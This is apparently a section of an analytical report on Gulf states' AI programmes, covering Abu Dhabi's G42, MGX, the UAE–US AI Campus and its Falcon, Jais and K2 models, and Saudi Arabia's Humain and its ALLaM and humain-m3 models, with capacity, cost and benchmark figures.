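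In February 2026 G42 and Cerebras announced a supercomputer for India with a capacity of 8 exaflops, or 8 billion billion calculations per second. Their partners are MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university, and C-DAC, an Indian state computing centre. The machine is to be in India and follow Indian data rules. G42 is offering India roughly what American companies offer the UAE, which is foreign technology on local soil with some local control. The project could bring influence as well as income to Abu Dhabi, but G42 cannot use it to escape US export law because Cerebras is an American supplier.

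### MGX as an investor

MGX was founded in 2024. It closed its first fund with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion more than it had sought, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026). Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reports that MGX aims to have more than $100 billion in assets.

MGX's best-known holdings are in three competing companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. MGX helped to lead OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, the fifth time it had added to its original investment, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). It also helped to lead a round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, joined a later one at $965 billion, and bought more shares when the company went public in November 2026. At the closing price on 19 November, MGX had an unrealised gain of about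 $20 billion on Anthropic, which it could still lose if the share price fell.

MGX also invests in data centers. With the American asset manager BlackRock and other partners, it bought the US company Aligned Data Centers in a deal valuing it at $40 billion. The buyers committed another $5 billion when they completed the purchase in July 2026 (Rahman, 2026, *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*). In France, MGX plans up to 3 GW of capacity with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral, which will have priority access.

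In Leber's terms, MGX makes Abu Dhabi a stakeholder in foreign AI, while G42 tries to make it a host and perhaps an exporter. MGX's shares in Anthropic and Aligned do not depend on chip exports to the Gulf, so Abu Dhabi would still profit from AI if Washington stopped shipments to G42. But minority shares do not give it control over any model, and they create hardly any jobs for Emiratis.

MGX also behaves much like a fund that seeks only profit. It backs several rivals because it cannot know which will win, and it spreads its purchases over many rounds to keep its average price down. The profit motive alone could explain this, so evidence of domestic political motives has to come from G42 and the campus, where Abu Dhabi has accepted more cost and risk to have the computers on its own territory.

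### The campus and the companies behind it

Donald Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. It was planned to hold 5 GW of data centres on a ten-square-mile site, powered by nuclear, solar and gas plants. The U.S. Department of Commerce presented it as a base from which American "hyperscalers" (very large cloud providers) could reach customers within 3,200 kilometres, an area home to nearly half of the world's population.

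A week later G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco launched Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster within the campus (mohamedbinzayed.ae, *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE*, 2025). It is named after Stargate, the American data centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Khazna builds the UAE cluster for G42, Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco supplies the network equipment. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster.

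How the partners share the cost is less clear. The cluster will cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), but the launch announcement gave no breakdown of who pays. Khazna's shareholders probably finance at least the buildings and expect to recover the money in rent. The chips usually cost more than the building, so the split depends largely on whether G42 or its American tenants buy them.

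The American terms reserve the computing power for US hyperscalers and officially approved cloud providers. No public figure exists for an Emirati share of the 5 GW. The closest indication is a draft agreement, described by Reuters in May 2025, under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year and G42 would receive a fifth of them. If the same ratio applied to the campus, G42 would have 1 GW, but the draft divided chips rather than capacity.

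Emiratis can still use the campus as customers of the companies that rent it. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI has since signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services. A ministry that buys access from OpenAI benefits from the technology, but OpenAI, an American company, decides which models to offer and can withdraw them.

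The campus therefore suits a government that wants better services and rental income more than one that wants independent computing power. A ruler who built AI mainly out of fear would be reluctant to let a foreign company operate it. But Abu Dhabi may have accepted these terms because the United States offered nothing better, and it may also believe that hosting American companies makes American protection more likely.

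### What exists so far

In early December 2026 no part of the campus was in regular service yet. Khazna had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW, or 4 per cent of the planned 5 GW, and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Commissioning means testing the power supply, cooling and networks before customers rely on them.

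| Project | Capacity | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First two buildings of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | Built, commissioning under way |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 MW | Khazna is mobilising for the next phase |
| Rest of the campus | 4,000 MW | Announced, layout under review |
| Khazna's AI data centre in Ajman | 100 MW | Close to delivery |
| Khazna's older data centres | About 30 sites in 2025 | Running |

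The first phase is running a few months late. In The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025), Khaldoon Al Mubarak promised that it would be ready by the third quarter of 2026. More than 5,000 workers were on the site at the time. By June 2026 the target had moved to the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). That is a modest delay for a project of this size, especially in a year when Iran attacked the UAE.

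The later phases are much less certain. Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, said in October 2025 that he aimed to complete the whole cluster within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). That month, G42 confirmed no date for anything beyond the first 200 MW, according to Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*. Khazna took about 19 months from the launch to finish buildings for 200 MW. To meet Al Naqbi's target, it would have to add four times as much in the remaining 22 months.

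Four people told Reuters in September 2026 that the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the UAE, because one large site is an easy target for missiles and drones. The Straits Times reports that officials are considering putting the most sensitive facilities inside mountains, which are mainly in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. G42 replied that work was going ahead as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the details. If the project spreads beyond Abu Dhabi, Tahnoon will need land from other ruling families, who may want something in return.

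### Chips, money and the loss of a patron

The United States could stop the expansion fastest, because every large chip shipment gives it another chance to refuse or to ask for more. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42, and Emirati officials said in mid-2026 that a first batch had arrived, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. Each chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server around it, so 35,000 would use about 70 MW, around a third of the capacity of the first two buildings. American tenants may fill the rest under their own licences, but the full 5 GW would take some 2.5 million chips at this rate.

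If the United States refused to license more chip exports, the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working, but the effect would grow over several years as competitors moved to newer chips and tenants took their work elsewhere. G42 could turn to Chinese suppliers, but it would lose its American partners and be left with buildings it had designed for Nvidia's equipment.

Abu Dhabi can fund the 1 GW cluster more easily than the full campus. The cluster's $30 billion equals 3 per cent of the assets of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority. At the same price per gigawatt, the full 5 GW would cost $150 billion, almost as much as the total budget surpluses that the International Monetary Fund, before the war, expected the UAE to run over five years. Abu Dhabi could pay by selling foreign investments, but it would more likely wait for tenants to sign up before building each new phase.

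That makes OpenAI's finances important to the emirate. MGX owns shares in the company, Khazna is building data centres for it, and Abu Dhabi's public bodies are becoming its customers. Lee reports that funds in the region may also join a new financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI could therefore be paying part of its rent with money that Abu Dhabi invested in it. As both shareholder and landlord, the emirate gains if OpenAI prospers and would lose if it ran short of cash. MGX's shares in Anthropic reduce the emirate's risk as a shareholder, but not the risk of an empty data centre in Abu Dhabi.

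Tahnoon's departure would mainly affect future decisions. The contracts for the first phase would stay in force, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who sits on G42's board and on the AI council, could keep the work going. Crown Prince Khaled would be an obvious successor on the council. He already has influence over the campus's electricity supply, because in January 2026 he took over from Tahnoon the ADQ wealth fund, which owns the Emirates Nuclear Energy Company. The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), and the plan relies partly on nuclear plants.

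Khaled could therefore slow the project even while his uncle remains in charge of G42, though he has shown no sign of wanting to. A ruler who took over the whole programme would inherit its buildings, partners and probably its managers. But he might not share Tahnoon's interest in technology, and he could decide that 1 GW was enough.

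## MBZUAI, the Falcon models and other Emirati models

American companies are to use most of the computing power planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. The emirate also pays two research bodies to build its own AI models, most of which are published for anyone to download. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes the Falcon models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 models and co-develops Jais, a family of Arabic models. Nearly all are language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, translate or write programs.

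### The two research bodies

TII is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, according to Al Ittihad's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق «فالكون إماراتي» ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). The emirate created the council in 2020 to set priorities for research and fund it. Its secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, advises the president on advanced technology and used to run EDGE, the state arms company. TII also researches cryptography, autonomous drones and directed energy, so Falcon is the most public part of a wider programme, some of which has military uses.

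MBZUAI is named after the UAE's president, who was crown prince of Abu Dhabi when the emirate announced the university in 2019. It took its first graduate students in 2021 and its first undergraduates in 2025. Abu Dhabi pays for scholarships that cover tuition and living costs. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, chairs the university's board of trustees.

Foreigners do much of the scientific work. The university's president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University. *Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia et al., 2023), which presented the first Jais model, had 31 authors, of whom 14 worked at MBZUAI, ten at the G42 company Inception and seven at the American chip maker Cerebras. In May 2025 MBZUAI opened the Institute of Foundation Models, which now builds the K2 series. According to *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026), the institute works from Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris.

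TII and MBZUAI have both published Arabic models, and both need the few researchers who know how to train large ones. A company that owned both would probably merge them. Abu Dhabi may believe that competition is worth the extra cost, or the officials who run the two bodies may each want to keep their own. The second explanation would fit the idea that AI projects supply posts for the elite, but governments elsewhere also fund rival laboratories.

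### Falcon

In 2023 TII published three Falcon models with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The largest, Falcon-180B, learned from 3.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023).

Most of that text came from RefinedWeb, a dataset that TII made from a public archive of web pages. Developers at the time usually added books, encyclopaedias and other selected sources, because they thought the quality of web pages alone was too low. TII filtered the pages more strictly. It blocked unwanted sites, stripped out menus and advertisements, discarded repetitive or machine-made text, and deleted passages that appeared on more than one page. Only about a tenth of the pages remained, but models trained on them alone did as well as models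 trained on selected sources. TII released 600 billion tokens of the dataset, which other developers could use without using Falcon.

TII trained the Falcon series on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon's cloud, so it did not need its own data centre or an export licence. Falcon-180B is an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, but other companies need TII's permission to sell access to it. The model needs at least 320 gigabytes of memory, eight times as much as Falcon-40B, according to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024). Few university laboratories had a machine that could run it.

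TII described Falcon-180B as "one of the three best language models in the world", alongside OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. Whether or not that ranking was justified in 2023, it has no bearing on where the UAE stands now. TII has not published a larger language model since.

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models, turned to smaller and more efficient models. Its Falcon-H1 series of 2025 runs from 0.5 billion to 34 billion parameters. Most language models rely on attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones and so needs more computation per token as the text gets longer. Each layer of Falcon-H1 combines attention with Mamba-2, a mechanism that carries forward a compressed summary of the text and uses a fixed amount of computation per token.

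Researchers have found this unusual design useful. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tests 84 variants of the smallest Falcon-H1, switching off one component at a time to see what each contributes, all on a single graphics chip. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) examines whether such a model can write a quick draft with its attention switched off. Both studies use Alibaba's Qwen models for comparison. They show a modest influence that comes from models small enough for other people to run.

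In October 2026 TII launched three models meant to reflect Emirati language and culture. One of them, Falcon-Emirati, specialises in the local dialect (Alsuwaidi, 2026, *Falcon-Emirati*). In the same week, *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026) presented a speech recognition model.

### Jais

Jais is named after the highest mountain in the UAE. MBZUAI, Inception and Cerebras released the first version, with 13 billion parameters, in 2023. Its successor has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained from scratch rather than adapted from a foreign model.

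The main difficulty is the shortage of Arabic text. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a collection of 624 billion Arabic tokens, to which the developers added 1.6 trillion tokens of other web text, mathematics and computer code. Arabic makes up only 28 per cent of the training material. The developers chose that share after training many small models on different mixtures, and found that some English improves a model's Arabic because knowledge carries over between the languages. Text in dialect, which Arabs speak but seldom use in formal writing, was scarcer still. The developers gathered about 600 million tokens in 17 varieties, or a thousandth of the Arabic total.

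They then trained Jais 2 on more than 20 million examples of instructions and good answers. The topics included Arabic poetry, cookery, Islamic questions and dream interpretation, a traditional practice that interests many people in the region. Where Arabic examples were lacking, they translated English ones.

Nearly all of Jais 2's training took place on Condor Galaxy 1 and 2, two of G42's Cerebras supercomputers in California. The licence allows commercial use, and the 70-billion-parameter version is also available as a chat app that runs on Cerebras chips. On two Arabic benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), Jais 2 scored higher than the other open models its developers tested. But it can handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, or about a dozen pages, which is too few for a long contract or court file.

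### From K2 Think to K2 Horizon

MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model specialising in mathematical reasoning, in September 2025. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) reported in *K2-Think* that the model matched or beat much larger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek v3.1. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon objected that some of the test problems had been in its training data, and that K2 Think had several attempts at each problem while the other models had one.

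K2 Think was also less Emirati than its launch suggested. The National's *UAE's MBZUAI launches K2 Think* (2025) presented the project as putting the UAE at the forefront of the AI race, but MBZUAI had built the model by further training Qwen2.5, which the Chinese company Alibaba gives away. This is common practice and much cheaper than training a model from scratch.

Within months, the university replaced that foundation with K2-V2, its own 70-billion-parameter base model, released in December 2025. It then built K2 Think V2 on top. Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2* calls the result "fully sovereign" and a milestone for the country's technological sovereignty, though one of the three organisations announcing it was the American company Cerebras.

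K2 Horizon followed on 3 September 2026, with six models of 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The largest is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 192 small networks, called experts, and route each token to eight of them, so the model uses only 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters per token. It therefore takes much less computation to train and run than its full size implies.

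The developers first trained the flagship on 15.1 trillion tokens and four of the smaller models on about 22 trillion each, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026). Other AI models generated about 10 trillion of the tokens in the training collection. The developers then raised the amount of text the flagship can handle from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. They trained five copies of it to specialise in different tasks, such as searching the web or using software, and merged them into one model.

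They did this on servers that each hold eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are subject to US export controls. None of the K2 Horizon models started from a foreign model's parameters, but three of the smaller ones copy the dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and the flagship's mixture-of-experts architecture follows a DeepSeek design.

Most developers of open-weight models release only the finished parameters. For K2 Horizon, MBZUAI also promised the training data and code, all under licences that permit commercial use. Cornelißen found the data still missing the day after the launch, but by November the university had released 21.6 terabytes of it, along with 380 snapshots of the models at different stages of training. It also documented problems of a kind that commercial laboratories usually do not disclose, including frequent instability that forced the team to rewind the flagship model's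 training 40 times.

This openness partly addresses Siegel's worry about censored chatbots, because outsiders can search the main training data for political bias. Developers usually teach a model what to refuse in later stages of training. For those stages, MBZUAI has released the programs that generate the data, so checking for bias would take more work.

### How much compute the models took

A standard formula estimates the number of calculations needed to train a language model as 6 × parameters × tokens. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training program corrects it. For Falcon-180B this gives:

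6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

The companies behind the leading closed models do not publish the figures needed for the same calculation. A rough yardstick is the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier models, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is about 26 times the compute used to train Falcon-180B. Some of today's best models may have needed less, because training has become more efficient.

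For a mixture of experts, the formula counts only the parameters at work on each token.

| Model | Parameters at work | Tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.8% |
| Jais 2 70B | 70 billion | 2.2 trillion | 0.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.9% |
| K2 Horizon 32B (2026) | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.2% |
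| K2 Horizon 375B (2026) | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.1% |

The largest of these training runs in 2026 was only about a tenth bigger than the one in 2023. K2 Horizon is far more capable than Falcon-180B because its developers had better methods and data, many of which other laboratories had published first.

The main training of all six K2 Horizon models required about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations. If each H200 chip runs at 40 per cent of its rated speed and rents for $3 an hour, that costs around $18 million. Salaries, failed experiments and generating synthetic text could multiply that several times, but the total would still be tiny beside the $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE. Training models therefore accounts for only a small part of Abu Dhabi's AI spending.

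A shortage of chips need not limit MBZUAI for much longer. If G42 used all 35,000 of its approved Blackwell chips to train one model, and each managed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in 33 days. G42 would have to turn away paying customers for that month, and MBZUAI would need the data and staff for a model of that size. If they don't attempt one once the chips are running, Abu Dhabi most likely prefers to rent out its computers.

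### Where the models stand in 2026

K2 Horizon is a good open-weight model but well behind the best closed ones. MBZUAI's own tests compared the flagship with four open-weight models released around the same time. It came first or second on most coding and "agentic" benchmarks, which measure how well a model carries out tasks with software tools, but did worse on expert scientific questions. The comparison left out Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model more than seven times the flagship's size.

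Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many benchmarks into an "Intelligence Index". K2 Horizon scored 47 on launch day, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, about the same as the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If the index did not change between July and early September, K2 Horizon started about ten points behind the best open-weight model.

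Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in the four days after the launch and again in October, so later scores are on a different scale. Its *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives K2 Horizon 31 points on a revised version, above the median of 18 for large open-weight models.

The October version uses harder tests, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found a much wider gap between open and closed models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. Two Chinese models shared the highest score among models that anyone could download, 32. K2 Horizon's parameters are public, so if Artificial Analysis has retested it, it scored at most 32 and is at least 26 points behind the leader. The Falcon and Jais models are much smaller and compete in other classes.

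### What the models are for

The clearest purpose of Jais and the latest Falcon models is to serve Arabic speakers. American and Chinese companies have little commercial reason to perfect their models' command of a dialect spoken by about a million Emirati citizens. A ministry can also run an open-weight model on its own servers, without sending citizens' data abroad. But Jais 2's developers claim only that it outperforms other open models, and residents can use ChatGPT in Arabic. Abu Dhabi's public bodies are signing up with OpenAI too. Demand for Arabic models also does not explain K2 Horizon, which MBZUAI designed for science, programming and office work. Training its 32-billion-parameter model alone took more than four times as much compute as training the larger Jais 2.

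Training researchers is a better explanation for K2 Horizon. Students and staff learn to build a large model only by building one, and scientists can publish their methods more freely at MBZUAI than at most companies. The technology site tbreak reports that the university also helps students start AI companies. Yet the institute has offices in California and France, presumably because some of the people it wants will not move to Abu Dhabi. The number of graduates who stay in the UAE, and the number who are Emirati, would be better evidence than any model of whether the country is gaining skills.

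The launches suggest that the developers want recognition, since they have chosen categories in which the UAE could come first or close to it. In 2023 Falcon-180B was the largest openly documented training run, and in 2025 K2 Think was a small model that rivalled big ones. MBZUAI (2026) announced K2 Horizon as the largest "fully open" models in history, and Combs (2026) repeated the claim in the headline *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*. All three descriptions avoid a direct contest with the best closed models. But a wish for headlines does not fully explain the release of the data, code and records of failed runs, because the parameters alone would have earned the coverage. These materials are useful mainly to other scientists, and Xing defends their release on those grounds: "Science works when others can see the data."

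Profit is a weak explanation for K2 Horizon. Anyone may use the model for free, and Artificial Analysis lists only one company that offers online access to it, also for free. Alibaba and other companies give models away too, but they hope to sell cloud services to the users. G42 could do the same, although its largest customers in Abu Dhabi are bringing their own models.

MBZUAI's models make the UAE only partly independent of foreign suppliers. With K2-V2, MBZUAI stopped relying on a Chinese base model, which removed a possible source of friction with Washington. It still depends on American chips and stores copies of its unfinished models on Amazon's servers. If OpenAI withdrew from the UAE, ministries could run K2 Horizon on chips already in the country, though the service would be weaker. They could do the same with a downloaded Chinese or American model, some of which are better. The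 advantage of having built K2 Horizon is that Abu Dhabi employs people who could repair, adapt and replace it if foreign companies stopped giving their models away.

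## Humain and Saudi Arabia's state-led AI programme

Saudi Arabia has given one company, Humain, most of the AI work that Abu Dhabi divides among a computing company, an investment company and two research bodies. Humain builds data centres, sells cloud computing, offers Arabic models, makes office software and invests in foreign AI companies. The kingdom started later than the UAE and has less money to spare. Humain is expanding while the fund that created it cuts back elsewhere.

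### From Vision 2030 to Humain

Vision 2030 said little about AI when Mohammed bin Salman presented it in 2016. The government first approached AI through its management of state records. In 2019 King Salman created the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) and placed under it the National Information Center, which had belonged to the security apparatus and runs government databases on citizens and residents. SDAIA also received an office that writes data rules and a National Center for AI that builds systems. Officials argued that 66 of the 96 goals in Vision 2030 depended on data and AI in some way.

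SDAIA published a national AI strategy in October 2020. It aimed for the kingdom to rank among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030, train 20,000 specialists, have 300 start-ups and attract 75 billion riyals ($20 billion) of investment. The strategy focused on using AI and teaching it, but after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, computing power became the most expensive part of any national programme. At the price of Stargate UAE, the $20 billion that SDAIA hoped to attract over a decade would not pay for one gigawatt of computing capacity.

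Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain on 12 May 2025, the day before Donald Trump arrived in Riyadh with a group of American executives. SDAIA kept its regulatory work and the state's data, while Humain took on the commercial work.

### Who owns Humain and what it took over

The crown prince chairs Humain, and its chief executive is Tareq Amin, who previously ran Aramco's digital subsidiary. The PIF, the kingdom's wealth fund, owned the whole company at first. In October 2025 the fund signed non-binding terms with Aramco to combine their AI businesses under Humain, according to the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية's *"أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026).

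Aramco completed the deal on 1 November 2026. It now owns 49 per cent of Humain and the PIF owns 51 per cent, according to Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026). Aramco is paying 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026 and handing over AI, computing and digital assets. It also plans to run AI for its oil and gas operations on Humain's computers, which would give Humain a large domestic customer. Aramco's chief executive, Amin Nasser, estimates that the company has gained $11.3 billion from technology since 2023, a significant part of it from AI.

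The deal splits the cost of Humain between the PIF and Aramco but brings in almost no private money. The Saudi state owns about 81 per cent of Aramco directly, and the PIF and its subsidiaries own another 16 per cent, so Aramco's private investors indirectly own only about 1 per cent of Humain. The PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, also chairs Aramco, so he held a senior post on both sides of the deal, much as Tahnoon bin Zayed did when MGX bought into Khazna.

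Humain took the Arabic model ALLaM from SDAIA. It adopted the 34-billion-parameter version and built its chatbot, Humain Chat, on it (Nacar, 2025, *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*). Most of what Humain started with therefore came from older state bodies, which supports Leber's view that a Gulf state's AI programme depends on the institutions it already has.

### Four lines of business

Humain's first business is data centres. It holds more than 200 plots where it could build them, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The Saudi contractor Al Moammar Information Systems has an order for 250 MW, worth more than 8.77 billion riyals ($2.3 billion). At Oxagon, the industrial port of the Neom development on the Red Sea, Humain and the Saudi company DataVolt are building the first 100 MW of a planned 360 MW. The cloud company Nebius may take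 up to 50 MW there, starting in late 2027.

The second business, cloud computing, rents out the machines inside those buildings. Humain has agreed to reserve at least 50 MW for the Canadian model developer Cohere, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, Qualcomm and xAI among Humain's other partners. Some of these companies sell equipment to Humain, some rent from it and some do both, so the number of partners is a poor guide to its revenue.

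Humain's third business is models, and its fourth is applications, which include Humain Chat, a line of computers called Horizon, and Humain One, a system for office work. In September 2026 Humain also bought a stake of undisclosed size in Arabic.AI, a company founded in the UAE. The two companies will start with translation, the digitisation of archives, and software agents that read contracts and tenders, according to Wamda's *Arabic.AI secures strategic investment from HUMAIN* (2026). Saudi ministries and state companies produce many such documents in Arabic, so Humain probably has its clearest advantage over American suppliers here. Humain plans to release more of its products in December 2026 and launch a service called HUMAIN+ in 2027 (Alhamawi, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, 2026).

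### How SDAIA trained ALLaM

SDAIA built most of the first ALLaM models by teaching Arabic to Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. In *ALLaM*, Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) report that Llama 2 had learned mostly from English and often broke Arabic words into single letters, which slowed training and reduced how much text the model could process at once. They added whole Arabic words and word parts to its vocabulary. They set each new entry's starting values to the average of those for the fragments it replaced, so the model did not have to learn the entry from scratch.

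They then trained the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models on another 1.2 trillion tokens, and the 70-billion-parameter model on half as many. Arabic made up 45 per cent of the mixture, and the rest was English and computer code. Half of the 540 billion Arabic tokens came from text originally written in Arabic. SDAIA's software translated the other half from English websites, books, encyclopaedia articles and scientific papers. The translations helped the models to connect the two languages, so they forgot less English as they learned Arabic. Another 7-billion-parameter model was trained from scratch, first on 4 trillion tokens of English and then on the same mixture.

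The training took about 5 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At the speed the researchers measured, roughly 150 trillion operations a second per chip, that comes to 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations for the whole family of models. TII used more than that to train Falcon-180B alone a year earlier.

SDAIA could also draw on the rest of the state. More than 400 experts and 160 government organisations helped compile the data, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). In the last stage of training, the developers trained ALLaM on pairs of good and bad answers to almost 26,000 prompts, including some on religion and human rights. SDAIA's testers helped decide which answers were good. Nothing in the paper shows that SDAIA used this stage to censor the model, which Siegel fears governments might do. Bari and colleagues could not say whether they would ever share the data used in the main stage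 of training. Unlike with K2 Horizon, outsiders can check ALLaM for political bias only by asking it questions.

### Test results and a Chinese successor

ALLaM was a strong Arabic model when it appeared. On Arabic MMLU, a set of school and university exam questions, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 76 per cent, against 41 per cent for Llama 2 and 62 per cent for the Emirati model Jais 30B. Human raters comparing answers side by side ranked the 13-billion-parameter version roughly level with the much larger Command R+ and behind only GPT-4. But Jais did far better than ALLaM on a test of everyday common sense.

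In a small later test of Humain Chat, Nacar ran 23 prompts five times each and had three AI models grade the answers out of five. Writing tasks scored 4.92 and dialects 4.21, but the separate results for the five dialects average only about 3.5, so 4.21 may be too high. Humain Chat usually understood dialect but replied in formal Arabic. When he asked about the weather in Riyadh in the dialect of central Arabia, it often answered in English.

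Newer models have since overtaken the small version of ALLaM. In November 2026 *Jais 3* (2026), which presents the next generation of the Emirati models, reported these scores on Arabic MMLU:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B (preview version) | 71.2% |
| Jais 2 8B | 70.4% |
| Jais 3 7B | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 95.6% |

The Jais developers ran this comparison and let the newer models reason at length before answering, which ALLaM cannot do. Even so, the general-purpose American models outperform every Arabic-focused model in the table. A Saudi ministry that wants the best answers in Arabic has little reason to choose ALLaM unless it also wants to keep its data in the kingdom.

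To get a stronger model, Humain commissioned one from the Shanghai company MiniMax, which it announced as humain-m3 on 3 September 2026 (HUMAIN, 2026). According to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3* (2026), the model has 428 billion parameters and builds on MiniMax's open-source M3, with further training on more than a trillion tokens of original Arabic. Humain says it averaged 89.4 per cent on seven Arabic tests and beat GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests do not show how the two models compare in programming or science, and Humain has so far offered its model only as a research preview.

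MBZUAI did the opposite when it replaced Alibaba's Qwen with its own base model. Humain apparently cares more about having a good Arabic product quickly than about building it itself. A government that wanted AI mainly for independence would probably have built its own model, as the Emiratis did. The order also means that Humain buys its best model from China and its chips from the United States, which Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) presents as a sign of deepening ties with both powers.

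### Announced, licensed, financed and running

Humain's plans are many times larger than anything it operates. Several entries in the table overlap because the same chips may count towards a purchase plan, a customer's data centre and the target for 2030. The conversions from chips to megawatts assume 2 kilowatts per chip, as they do for the Abu Dhabi campus.

| Item | Size | Stage in early December 2026 |
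|---|---|---|
| Target for 2034 | Over 6 GW | Announced |
| Target for 2030 | 1.9 GW or 3 GW | Announced |
| Nvidia chips that Humain said it would buy | 600,000 (about 1.2 GW) | Announced |
| Data centre with xAI | 500 MW | Announced |
| Expansion with Nvidia, October 2026 | 84 MW | Announced |
| Nvidia chips with US approval, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 (about 70 MW) | Licensed |
| Substations and power lines | Up to 1 GW | Financed |
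| Chips bought with a state loan | About 25 MW | Financed |
| Venture with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | First AMD systems live since August 2026 |
| All data centres in the kingdom, whoever owns them | 467 MW in early 2026 | Running |

Humain has given two capacity figures for 2030. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reported in September that the company was working towards 1.9 GW of computing capacity, while the statement on the Aramco deal in November gave 3 GW of data centre capacity. Humain may have raised its target in between. It may also have counted differently, since a data centre needs electricity for cooling as well as for computers. If its data centres needed 1.4 times as much power as the computers alone, 1.9 GW of computers would require about 2.7 GW in total, which would account for most of the gap.

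Either target is very ambitious. According to official figures, the kingdom's data centre capacity grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026. To reach 3 GW, Humain would have to build more than six times that capacity in four years.

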